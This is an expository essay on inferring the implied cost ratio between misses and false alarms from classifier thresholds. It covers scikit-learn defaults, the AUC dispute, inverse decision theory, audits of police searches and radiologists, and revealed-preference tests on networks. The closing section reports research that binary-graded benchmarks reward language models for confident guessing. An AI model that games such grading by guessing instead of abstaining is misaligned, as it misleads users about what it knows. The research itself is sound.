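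A fixed error rate also makes R depend on the model. At a false positive rate of 1%, improving the separation from one to two standard deviations lowers R from 15.9 to 7.0, although the policy and the number of false alarms haven't changed. The better model catches 37 positives instead of 9. But an operator who still believed a miss was 15.9 times as bad as a false alarm should have lowered the cut-off, which would have raised the false positive rate to 2.8% and caught 53 positives.

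Further improvement can raise R again. If d is the distance between the class means, the likelihood ratio at score t is e^(dt − d²/2). A false positive rate of 1% puts the cut-off at 2.33. At that cut-off, the likelihood ratio is highest when d is also 2.33, so R falls to its minimum of 6.6 at that distance and rises to 8.3 by the time d is 3. An auditor who knows only that the model has improved therefore can't predict whether R rose or fell.

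A review budget fixes the number of flags instead. If a team can check 1% of cases, it checks those with the highest scores, and R for the middle model is 5.3. If traffic doubles and the team stays the same size, it can check only 0.5% of cases, and R falls to 2.9. If traffic stays the same but the share of positives doubles to 2%, R falls to 2.0, so during a wave of fraud the team acts as if missing a fraud had become less serious.

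These figures don't necessarily reflect the operator's values. A team that uses its whole budget might want to flag many more cases but lack the people to review them. It could have flagged fewer, so its decisions show that R is at least 5.3, but they don't set an upper limit. A regulator's cap on false alarms has the same effect.

When the number of flagged cases is fixed at K, choosing between models doesn't require a cost ratio. Each additional catch removes one miss and one false alarm, so the model with more catches has the lower total cost for every R. This is why Flores and colleagues find that precision among the top K cases, the true positive rate among the top K and a full cost calculation all rank models in the same order. They distinguish these linked decisions, such as allocating intensive care beds, from independent ones, where flagging one case doesn't use up a place that another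 needs. The ratio still matters for deciding how large K should be.

### The defaults in scikit-learn

A default cut-off can build a cost ratio into a system without anyone choosing it. The scikit-learn library's guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* separates estimating a probability, such as the chance of rain, from making a decision, such as whether to take an umbrella. One function returns probabilities, and another, `predict`, returns decisions using a hard-coded cut-off of 0.5. The guide describes such rules as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives the example of doctors who would rather order needless tests than miss a tumour.

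The library's `TunedThresholdClassifierCV` uses cross-validation to find the cut-off that maximizes balanced accuracy, unless the user names another metric. The guide warns users to choose a metric that is meaningful for their purpose. Tuning with the default metric changes R from 1 to the number of negatives per positive.

Neither default may be close to the real costs. One of scikit-learn's own examples uses 284,807 card payments, of which 492 are fraudulent. Tuning for balanced accuracy gives an R of 578 at that base rate. The example also assigns costs in euros. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains €50, and accepting one loses the whole amount. Refusing a legitimate payment loses €5, and accepting one earns 2% of the amount. For a payment of a euros,

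R = (50 + a) / (5 + 0.02a).

The correct R is about 10 for the smallest payments, 21 for €100 and 42 for €1,000, and it never reaches 50. The default cut-off implies an R at least ten times too low, and the tuner's default metric implies one more than eleven times too high. Even with the wrong ratio implied by a cut-off of 0.5, a logistic regression earned €244,920 on the test payments, compared with €221,445 from accepting them all without a model.

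The guide also illustrates tuning with a model whose cut-off drops from 0.5 to around 0.02, and attributes the metric to an insurance company. But the guide's source files link the illustration to the German credit example, where the stated ratio is only 5, so the mention of insurance is probably a mistake. With the tuner's default metric on those data, where 30% of customers are bad risks, R would have been 2.3.

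Both defaults were still in scikit-learn's development guide in May 2026. *Version 1.9* (2026), scikit-learn's release notes for that June, announces a related change. `LogisticRegressionCV`, which uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalize large parameters, currently picks the setting with the highest accuracy. From version 1.11 it will use log loss, which matches what logistic regression minimizes. This should help it choose models with better probabilities, but `predict` will still apply a cut-off of 0.5, so R will still be 1 if the scores are calibrated. The same release adds a function that computes a metric at every possible cut-off, which makes it easier to compare cut-offs.

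### The dispute over the area under the ROC curve

Many researchers avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The AUC doesn't determine a cut-off, so if the records show only that engineers picked the model with the highest AUC, the auditor can't infer R from them and has to find out how someone later set the cut-off.

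Hand objects that the AUC still contains assumptions about costs, and that these differ from model to model. When R is unknown, a reasonable way to compare models is to decide how likely each value of R is, find each model's lowest cost at each value, and average those costs, weighted by likelihood. For a given model, every R has a best cut-off, so a distribution over ratios is also a distribution over cut-offs. Hand shows that the AUC is equivalent to such an average if the cut-offs have the same distribution as the model's scores. Translating those cut-offs back into ratios gives a different distribution for each model.

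The effect is easiest to see with calibrated models, where a score of s corresponds to a ratio of (1 − s) / s. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, and two models sort them as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 80% for 50 cases, 6.3% for 950 | 18% for 500 cases, 2% for 500 |
| AUC | 0.694 | 0.722 |
| Ratios that the AUC averages over | 0.25 (5% of the weight) and 14.8 (95%) | 4.6 (50%) and 49 (50%) |
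| Lowest cost if R is 1 | 70 | 100 |
| Lowest cost if R is 20 | 900 | 610 |

Costs are in units of one false alarm. Model B has the higher AUC, but model A has the lower cost if misses and false alarms are equally bad. Researchers already knew that AUC could mislead in this way when ROC curves cross, which happens often. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues in which a single classifier was best along the whole curve on only one of ten datasets. His new point, shown in the third row, is that model A's AUC mostly reflects its performance at a ratio of about 15, while model B's AUC gives that ratio no weight. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

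Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept the algebra but reject the premise that operators always use the best cut-off for their costs. Operators may not know about ROC analysis, and a cut-off that was best on validation data may not be best on new data. They assume instead that the operator uses the score of a randomly chosen case as the cut-off, whatever the costs are. They also assume that the false alarm's share of the two costs, 1/(1 + R), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This distribution is the same for all models. If the two costs add up to 2, the expected cost per case is

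2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + [π² + (1 − π)²] / 2,

where π is the base rate. A higher AUC always means a lower expected cost, so the AUC has at least one coherent interpretation in terms of costs.

This interpretation probably fits few operators. At a base rate of 10%, the formula gives a cost of 0.465 for model A and 0.460 for model B. Even a model that ranked every positive above every negative would have a cost of 0.41, because a random cut-off usually falls among the negatives and flags about half of them. Flagging nothing would have a cost of 0.10. The interpretation is consistent, but when positives are rare, it describes an operator who would do better not to use the system.

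Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2013), in *ROC Curves in Cost Space*, give the operator a more sensible rule, in which the share of flagged cases rises with the cost of a miss. Expected cost still falls linearly as the AUC rises. In the simplest version, the share flagged is R/(1 + R), so an operator with an R of 1 flags half of all cases even if only 1% are positive. A second version avoids this by accounting for the base rate. Both need a batch of cases to rank, so they suit a team that reviews a daily queue better than a filter that must answer each request immediately.

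The two sides disagree less than the word "incoherent" suggests. Flach and colleagues agree that the AUC is a sound measure of ranking and that Hand is criticizing its use as a measure of classification. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues concede that the AUC is coherent for anyone who thinks the relative seriousness of errors is irrelevant to performance. For choosing a system that will make decisions at a known or roughly known R, Hand's argument is stronger, because neither a model's own scores nor a random cut-off is related to that R.

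Hand's alternative, the *H measure*, averages each model's lowest cost over the same distribution of cost ratios. His 2009 default is centred on equal costs. By default, later software by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues puts the most weight on the ratio that balanced accuracy implies, on the grounds that people would probably treat errors on a rare class as more serious. Hand had criticized the use of that ratio as a matter of convenience. The H measure also gives weight to other ratios, and users can set their own distribution, but the software's default still peaks at a ratio set by the number of cases in each class.

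### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed how often these metrics appear in research. They collected 2,610 papers from the 2024 meetings of three conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability of automated systems) and CHIL (machine learning in health care). They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify the papers with binary classifiers and list their metrics. The percentages are shares of the papers with binary classifiers, and a paper can report several metrics.

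| Metric | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

At CHIL, 78.8% of papers reported the AUC. Metrics that score the probabilities themselves, such as log loss, were rare at every venue, appearing in under 15% of papers overall and under 5% at ICML.

Repeating the analysis with a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the same general pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers. They found the results for accuracy and the two areas reliable, while precision and recall sometimes required a judgement call. The large gaps between conferences are probably real, but the decimals mean little. The metric a paper reports may also differ from the one used to set a deployed system's cut-off. Still, in the survey, more than half of the classifier papers at two of the conferences report a metric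 that weights misses and false alarms equally.

Flores and colleagues recommend averaging costs over a range of ratios when the exact one is uncertain. Two common scores do this. The *Brier score*, the mean squared error of the probabilities, averages the lowest cost over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Log loss gives equal weight to each doubling of R, so very high and very low ratios count for more than in the Brier score. Both scores include ratios that nobody would defend, and the Brier score puts only 1.3% of its weight on the cut-offs used for tamoxifen, 1.66% to 3%.

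They therefore derive versions of both scores that average over only a chosen range. To compute the bounded Brier score, one moves any prediction outside the range to its nearest end, calculates the squared error, and subtracts the error that perfect predictions would have if moved the same way. Dividing by the width of the range gives the average cost.

They tested the bounded scores on four models that predict breast cancer risk, one of which they had modified to use an internal cut-off of 2%. The modified model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the other three (lower is better). When the score was limited to cut-offs between 1.66% and 3%, the modified model scored 18% lower than the others. A hospital that selected by the ordinary score would have rejected the model with the lowest misclassification loss at the cost ratios its doctors use.

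## What can be inferred when the system is not optimal

The formulas so far assume that a system makes the lowest-cost decisions available to it, but many systems don't. For example, a moderator at the end of a shift overlooks things, and a network whose training stopped too early ranks cases badly.

We can still calculate the exchange rate between misses and false alarms when the system is not optimal. If marginal cases contain 13 negatives for every positive, a slightly lower cut-off would catch one more positive for every 13 extra false alarms, whether someone chose the cut-off carefully or left it at the default. We need to assume optimality to infer from this rate that the decision-maker acts as if a miss were 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the decision-maker knew and was free to do.

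### Inverse decision theory

*Inverse decision theory* is the attempt to infer costs from decisions. Researchers had applied it to doctors' treatment choices before *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gave the first statistical analysis of when it works and how much data it needs.

In this model, a decision-maker looks at each case and either flags it or lets it through. An observer sees the same information and the decisions, and knows the true probability q that each case is positive. An optimal decision-maker follows the cut-off rule and flags a case when q is at least c = 1 / (1 + R). The observer therefore only has to find c, which lies between the highest q let through and the lowest q flagged.

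The number of decisions this takes depends on how many cases fall near the cut-off. Suppose the observer wants to know c to within ε. It is enough to see one case in the band of width ε just above c and one in the band just below. Let p_c be the density of cases around the cut-off, so that each band holds a share of at least p_c × ε. The chance that m random cases all fall outside a given band is at most e^(−m × p_c × ε), and there are two bands. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, the observer needs

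m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

In the worked example from earlier sections, with normally distributed scores two standard deviations apart, a base rate of 1% and an R of 13.4, c is 0.069. About 950 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, which puts R between 11.6 and 15.8. Sampling and labelling marginal cases took about 87,000 cases of traffic to give a slightly wider range. This method needs fewer cases only because the observer knows q for every case. Laidlaw and Russell concede that observers rarely do in practice.

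No method can do much better in general. Laidlaw and Russell prove that every method needs at least log(1/(2δ)) / (8 × p_c × ε) decisions on some problem with the same density. At 95% confidence, this lower bound is about a thirteenth of the number above.

As with the tamoxifen cut-offs, small differences in c change R most when c is low. When c is 0.02, an error of 0.01 either way puts R between 32 and 99. For rare, serious harms, the observer therefore needs a much smaller ε, which requires more decisions.

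Clear-cut cases provide no information about c, so if every case is certain, no method can recover it, however many decisions the observer sees. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller who tests negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, whether they care mostly about public health or mostly about freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with these different priorities may disagree.

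The same problem affects benchmarks for filters. Suppose every request in a test set has either a 0.1% or a 99.9% chance of being harmful, and a filter flags exactly those with a 99.9% chance. Its decisions are consistent with any R from 1/999 to 999. Better information also makes R harder to recover, because it leaves fewer cases in doubt. If the classes in the worked example were three standard deviations apart instead of two, the observer would need about 1,970 decisions instead of 950.

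### When the decision-maker uses only some of the information

Laidlaw and Russell also allow for a decision-maker that is suboptimal because it ignores some of the available information. Their example is a doctor in a hectic emergency room who uses only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. An observer who knows which information the doctor uses can still apply the method by replacing q with the probability of a heart attack given only those two measurements. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same.

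Sensible decisions can look incoherent if q is based on information the system doesn't have. Suppose a filter reads only the text of a request, while an auditor also knows the age of the account. Based on text alone, one group of requests has a 2% chance of being harmful and another has a 0.8% chance. Half of each group comes from new accounts and half from old ones. In the first group, the chance of harm is 3.5% for new accounts and 0.5% for old ones. In the second, it is 1.4% for new accounts and 0.2% for old ones. A filter with an R of 99 flags everything in the first group and nothing in the second. The auditor therefore sees it flag requests with a 0.5% chance of harm and pass requests with a 1.4% chance, which no single cut-off on the auditor's probabilities could produce. Using the text-based probabilities instead, the auditor can infer that the cut-off is between 0.8% and 2%, so R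 is between 49 and 124.

An auditor who doesn't know what information the system uses must infer that from the decisions, along with the cost ratio. Laidlaw and Russell show that this is possible under a technical smoothness condition, but the number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the error. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many decisions rather than twice as many.

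If the observer makes only the looser assumption that the decision-maker's total cost is within some small margin of the lowest possible, even unlimited data can't identify c. An auditor therefore can't defend a doubtful estimate just by saying that the system is "nearly" optimal, because the way it falls short also matters.

Random errors can also distort the inferred ratio. Suppose a moderator has a cut-off of 2% but clicks the wrong button once in a hundred cases. The moderator will eventually flag a request with a 0.01% chance of being harmful. If that flag is treated as deliberate, it implies an R of at least 9,999. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) distinguishes noise that enters after the decision-maker has found the best choice, such as a misclick, from noise in the objective itself, as when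 a moderator is stricter on some days than on others. The paper models each kind explicitly and estimates a region of plausible parameters instead of a single value. In its simulations, these regions contained the true value about as often as they should and shrank as the data grew. The method is for convex optimization problems, not yes-or-no cut-offs, but an auditor has to make the same distinction, because a reviewer whose cut-off varies acts on a range of ratios, while one who misclicks acts on a single ratio and makes some errors.

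### A poor ranking that looks like an unusual ratio

The most serious confusion is between a decision-maker that values errors oddly and one that simply can't tell cases apart. Suppose 1,000 cases fall into three groups according to the evidence:

| Evidence | Cases | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Weak | 700 | 7 | 1% |

Three reviewers all have an R of 15, so each flags a case when it seems at least 6.25% likely to be positive. The first can tell strong, medium and weak evidence apart. The second can recognize strong evidence but can't tell medium from weak, so the other 900 cases all look 3% likely to be positive. The third can't tell any of the cases apart, so each one looks 7.7% likely to be positive.

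| What the reviewer can recognize | Flags | Caught (of 77) | False alarms | R inferred from the full evidence | R inferred from what the reviewer saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | Strong and medium | 70 | 230 | 9 to 99 | 9 to 99 |
| Strong evidence only | Strong | 50 | 50 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Nothing | Everything | 77 | 923 | 99 or more | 12 or more |

An auditor who assumes that every reviewer can read the evidence would wrongly report that one hardly minds misses and another minds them enormously. The reviewers have the same priorities, so retraining them to change those priorities would do harm. Their total costs differ only because their skill differs. At an R of 15, the total cost is 335 for the reviewer who recognizes all three groups, 455 for the one who recognizes only strong evidence, and 923 for the one who recognizes nothing.

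All the ranges in the table's last column include the true value of 15, but the auditor can compute them only by knowing what each reviewer could see. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to estimate skill and preference together.

### Police searches and radiologists

The *outcome test*, a common check for discrimination in police searches of drivers, compares how often searches find contraband in different groups. A lower success rate in one group seems to show that officers search its members on weaker evidence.

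The comparison can mislead because a success rate, like precision, depends mostly on cases far from the cut-off. Suppose officers search every driver who has at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband. Each driver's chance is either 5% or 60% in group A, and either 5% or 30% in group B. Searches succeed 60% of the time in group A and 30% in group B, although the officers use the same cut-off for both groups. Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

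In 2017, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel proposed a *threshold test* and applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. For each group in each police department, the records show how many drivers officers searched and how many searches succeeded. The test fits a statistical model to both figures by estimating each group's distribution of risk and the cut-off above which officers search. A wider distribution means that officers can better tell risky drivers from others, while the cut-off reflects their preference. The estimated cut-offs were lower for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers.

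Two figures can't determine both a whole distribution and a cut-off, so the model assumes a shape for the distributions and shares information between departments. If real risks have a different shape, the estimated cut-offs may be wrong. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for each group instead, and argue that their guarantees may make this more attractive than the threshold test. But those guarantees require the true probability for every driver, and the threshold test is used when those probabilities are unknown.

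Radiologists offer a cleaner comparison, because hospitals often assign patients to them more or less at random. Suppose two radiologists see similar patients, 10% of whom have pneumonia, and both have an R of 20. For the skilled one, the evidence separates the classes by two standard deviations, and for the weaker one by only one. If each uses the best cut-off, the results per 1,000 patients are:

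| Radiologist | Patients diagnosed | Pneumonias missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 339 | 8 |
| Weaker | 646 | 10 |

The weaker radiologist misses ten pneumonias, whereas a skilled radiologist with as many false alarms would miss about one. An auditor who looked only at false alarms and assumed equal skill would wrongly put the weaker radiologist's R at about 121.

With both error rates, the auditor can estimate skill and preference separately. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread, the auditor can convert each rate to standard deviations. The weaker radiologist's true positive rate of 90.3% converts to 1.3, and the false positive rate of 61.7% converts to 0.3. The difference, 1, measures the radiologist's skill and determines their ROC curve, which has a slope of 0.45 at these rates. With nine healthy patients per sick one, R is 9 / 0.45, or 20.

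David Chan, Gentzkow and Yu used this idea in a 2022 study of pneumonia diagnoses. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it, whereas they should have missed less if radiologists differed only in preference. In the study's model, differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in diagnosis. The results also suggest that less skilled radiologists use lower cut-offs because they are less sure and consider a miss worse than a false alarm, as in the example. Comparing diagnosis rates alone would have made them look unusually cautious.

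### Testing image classifiers for a consistent utility

Economists have a more general method, the *revealed-preference test*, which needs no assumption about the shape of the evidence. The test checks whether any set of values could make all of someone's choices optimal. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) applied such a test to neural networks in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*.

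The data are the labels that several networks give to the same test images. Let p_k(x, a) be the share of images that belong to class x and get label a from network k. Let u_k(x, a) be the utility of that outcome for network k, and c_k the cost of learning to tell images apart as well as network k does. c_k need not correspond to electricity or computing time. The test is to find utilities and learning costs that satisfy two sets of inequalities.

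One set has the name *no improving action switches*. For all labels a and b,

Σ_x p_k(x, a) × [u_k(x, b) − u_k(x, a)] ≤ 0.

This condition means that replacing one label with another everywhere would not raise network k's total utility. For two classes, it gives the same bounds on R as a single operating point does, for example 11.1 to 9,890 for the chatbot filter.

The other set, *no improving attention cycles*, compares networks. For every pair j and k,

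Σ_a max_b Σ_x p_j(x, a) × u_k(x, b) − c_j ≤ Σ_a Σ_x p_k(x, a) × u_k(x, a) − c_k.

In words, if network k replaced what it has learned with what network j has learned, then relabeled the images to maximize its own utility, its utility minus the learning cost would not increase. This comparison requires at least two networks.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tested five network designs on CIFAR-10, each with three learning-rate schedules. For each of the 15 combinations, they compared 20 networks trained for 10 to 200 epochs. All 15 passed. The average margin, adjusted for the size of the utilities, was 0.0087 when each network could have its own utility and 0.0004 when all 20 had to share one. With separate utilities, the margin averaged 0.0035 for the older designs, LeNet and AlexNet, and 0.0122 for the other three.

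Any collection of reasonably good networks with different accuracies can pass this test. Suppose that images labelled "cat" are more often cats than anything else, and likewise for every other label. Then using accuracy as the utility satisfies the first set of inequalities. Giving more accurate networks both a higher value for accuracy and a higher learning cost satisfies the second. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, acknowledges that the test loses specificity when both the utility and the learning cost are unknown, and recommends requiring a margin. But it is hard to judge whether a margin of 0.0087 is large without knowing what margin a network that wasn't maximizing anything would achieve.

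The answer is a set of utilities because the data consist of finitely many inequalities. Every utility that satisfies them all explains the labels equally well. To get a single example from each set, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy chose the *sparsest* utility, the one with the smallest total size of entries after fixing its overall scale. For VGG16, one of the newer designs, this example gives the following utilities for correct labels:

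| Learning-rate schedule | Trucks | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Step size halved every 20 epochs | 170.7 | 1.4 |
| Step size halved every 30 epochs | 11.9 | 146.0 |
| Step size halved every 40 epochs | 17.1 | 20.3 |

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy conclude from the first row that VGG16 prioritizes classifying trucks correctly about 100 times more than ships. With the next schedule, ships get 12 times the utility of trucks, although the dataset has the same number of each. Probably many different utilities fit the labels, and small changes in the data move the sparsest one a long way. That is much more likely than ships becoming important because the step size was halved less often. An auditor should report the whole set of utilities that fit, or at least its extremes for the comparison that matters.

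The fitted utilities can still predict behaviour well, even if they don't identify a preference. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy trained networks on images with several levels of added noise, fitted utilities for each level and interpolated between them. The interpolated utilities predicted each class's accuracy at a new noise level to within 5.9 percentage points.

### Whether a learner minimizes its stated loss

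The test is stricter when the utility is known in advance, as it is when engineers have written down the loss function, because only the learning cost is then unknown. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) applied this test to networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with training weights of 2.3, 9 and 99 to 1. They used the same task in their work on recovering weights from scores.

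They separated two questions. One is whether the networks' scores suit the loss, given what the networks have learned. The scores passed this test, as in the X-ray experiment described earlier. The other is whether the networks have learned what is most useful for that loss. If training chose the best option from a fixed set of things it could learn, then training with a weight of 99 should give the lowest loss at a weight of 99. To test this, Caplin and colleagues took the information in each set of predictions, rescaled the scores to suit each loss, and compared the results:

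| Loss measured with a weight of | Trained at 2.3 | Trained at 9 | Trained at 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| 9 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| 99 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

Training at 2.3 gave the lowest loss in every row. The differences are tiny, about 0.4% in the last row, but Caplin and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of a fixed set (p = 0.0014).

They then allowed learning to have a cost, as in the test of image classifiers, and the results are consistent with this version. Swapping the information between the networks trained at 99 and 2.3 would lower one loss by 0.00005 but raise the other by 0.00012, so the total would rise. The networks behave as if they accepted a higher learning cost when the weight on pneumonia was lower. The support for this is weak, because the results fitted the model in only 53% of samples when Caplin and colleagues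 resampled their data.

The passed test matters more than the failed one for recovering R, because a network that has learned less than it could may still act on an R of 99. But its developers can't assume that it learned what someone with that ratio would most want to know.

### Decisions that take time

So far, each decision-maker has either flagged a case or let it through. Many can also gather more information before deciding. A doctor can order another test, and a moderator can look at an account's history.

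The option to gather more information before deciding hides the marginal cases. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose chance of disease is above 90%, sends home those below 1%, and orders more tests for everyone in between. Treating and sending home would be equally good at some probability between 1% and 90%, but patients in that range always get another test. The doctor's final decisions therefore show only that the cost ratio R is between 1/9 and 99.

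The cost of waiting can narrow the range. Suppose the next test is perfect and costs 1 unit, and the doctor is indifferent between testing and treating at a 90% chance of disease, and between testing and not treating at a 1% chance. At 90%, a 10% chance of a false alarm costs as much as the test, so a false alarm costs 10. At 1%, a 1% chance of a miss costs as much as the test, so a miss costs 100. R is therefore 100/10 = 10. It doesn't depend on the test's cost, because doubling that cost would double both error costs.

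Krishnamurthy treats the general case, in which evidence arrives gradually and is never conclusive, as *inverse sequential hypothesis testing*. He sets the cost of each further observation to 1 and measures both error costs in that unit. The analyst needs the error rates and average waiting time from at least two settings in which the errors have different costs. The inequalities from the previous test then give a set of possible error costs.

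A simpler version, *inverse quickest detection*, shows how the comparison works. Operators use the same monitor in two buildings to raise an alarm soon after a server breaks down. In building A, its alarms come 5 minutes late on average, and 10% are false. In building B, they come 12 minutes late on average, and 3% are false. Let f be the cost of a false alarm, in minutes of delay. If the monitor's settings are optimal, using B's settings in building A would be no better, so 5 + 0.10f ≤ 12 + 0.03f, and f is at most 100 in building A. By the same argument, f is at least 100 in building B, and neither bound could be found from one building's data alone.

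The inferred cost ratio also depends on deadlines. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) includes the risk that something happens before the decision is made, such as a complication while a doctor is still testing. This risk can depend on both the disease and the test. Suppose that in the example with a perfect test, sick patients have a 5% chance of a complication during the test, and a complication costs 100. Testing someone with a 90% chance of disease then costs 5.5 units in all, so a false alarm costs 55. Testing someone with a 1% chance costs 1.05, so a miss costs 105. R falls from 10 to 1.9, although the doctor's behaviour is the same. An analyst who ignored complications would underestimate the cost of a false alarm, because the doctor would seem to stop testing out of tolerance for false alarms rather than fear of delay.

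Jarrett and van der Schaar model decision-makers as updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but they say that real decision-makers most likely do not. They use the model as a compact description of behaviour.

The ambiguity is greater when decisions form a long sequence. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer estimates a reward function from what someone does over many steps. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any data. Even if the observer rules out that reward, many others lead to the same behaviour.

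Suppose a car brakes for what turns out to be a shadow. The braking might have an immediate cost of 10 in discomfort, or an immediate cost of 1 plus a 10% chance of a rear-end collision that costs 90. The expected cost is 10 in both cases. If hitting a pedestrian costs 1,000, the car should brake in the same situations either way, so an observer can't tell from its braking which description is right.

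This ambiguity doesn't change the cost ratio at the moment of braking. If braking and not braking are equally good for marginal cases, the number of shadows per pedestrian among those cases is the ratio of the two errors' total future costs, which is 100 here. The observer can't tell from the braking alone how those costs are spread over later steps. Someone who wants R for a single kind of decision can therefore often avoid the ambiguity, as long as they don't claim to know the whole reward function.

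### Whether an "as if" cost is a cost

A common objection to all these methods is that a cut-off may not reflect anyone's view of how serious one error is relative to the other. A hospital may flag few patients because it has few beds, a judge may require strong evidence because the law does, and a nurse may ignore moderate scores because the previous model gave too many of them. According to this objection, calling the result a cost ratio attributes values to people who never expressed them.

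The usual reply is that the system still trades one kind of error for the other, whatever the reason. If there are 13 healthy patients for every sick one just below the hospital's cut-off, the hospital leaves one sick patient unflagged there for every 13 false alarms it avoids. The harm to that patient is the same even if the hospital chose the cut-off because it was short of beds.

This reply is right about the consequences but doesn't settle who is responsible or what would change the outcome. The three cases differ in this respect.

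When capacity is limited, the inferred ratio reflects the values of whoever set the budget, if it reflects anyone's. Suppose the hospital's doctors think a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but limited capacity keeps the ratio that the auditor infers at the margin down to 13.4. One more flag would avoid harm worth about 2.5 false alarms on average. If an extra bed costs less than that, the hospital's managers are acting on a lower ratio than its doctors would, and the auditor's figure is evidence about the managers' values. If no more beds are available at any price, the figure isn't evidence about anyone's values.

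When a legal limit sets the cut-off, the cost ratio inferred from it is that of the legislators or the court. An auditor can test whether the law sets the cut-off by checking whether it changes with the rule, over time or across a border. Similarly, adding staff should lower a cut-off that limited capacity had kept high, but should not change one that was freely chosen.

When someone distrusts the scores, the ratio she intends can differ from the one that results. Suppose the nurse acts on scores of 0.3 or more because she thinks that only 5% of patients with a score of 0.3 are ill. She is willing to accept 19 false alarms for one catch. If the scores are calibrated, 30% of those patients are ill, and she is accepting only 2.3 false alarms per catch. An auditor should report 19 to describe her values, or 2.3 to describe what happens to patients. Showing her the outcomes of past cases would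 probably bring the two ratios closer together, since her own values imply acting on much lower scores.

The reply also goes too far if it suggests that every miss was necessary to avoid false alarms. A system below the ROC convex hull, or a reviewer who can't read the evidence, makes some errors that don't reduce errors of the other kind. Better ranking could reduce both misses and false alarms, and those errors can't be explained or justified by any cost ratio.

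## Language models trained to answer, abstain or refuse

A language model makes some yes-or-no decisions when it writes text, such as whether to answer a question or say that it doesn't know, and whether to comply with a request or refuse. Each decision can go wrong in two ways, and training affects how many errors of one kind the model will make to avoid an error of the other.

### The penalty for a wrong answer

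Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts k points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect p − k × (1 − p) points from answering. This is more than 0 when

p > k / (1 + k).

The rule is the cut-off rule for classifiers in another form. A positive case is a question the model would get wrong, and abstaining flags a question as positive. A wrong answer is a miss and costs k more than abstaining. Abstaining from a question the model would have got right is a false alarm and costs 1. So R equals k, and the model should abstain when its chance of being wrong is at least 1 / (1 + k).

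Only the ratio of the penalty to the reward matters. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives models 4 points for a right answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, so k is 1/8, 1/4 or 1/2. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a right answer and deducts τ for a wrong one, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds τ. It adds that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model's confidence matches its chance of success.

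Most tests of language models set k to 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong. "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score and may raise it. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements, which amounts to a negative k. Kalai and colleagues argue that optimizing models for such tests encourages confident falsehoods.

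"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence target t in each question, along with a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.) The paper doesn't claim that these penalties measure harm. It describes a penalty based on real harm as ideal but impractical, because such a penalty would depend on the application and the users.

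A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the grading can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher for any k above 0.08.

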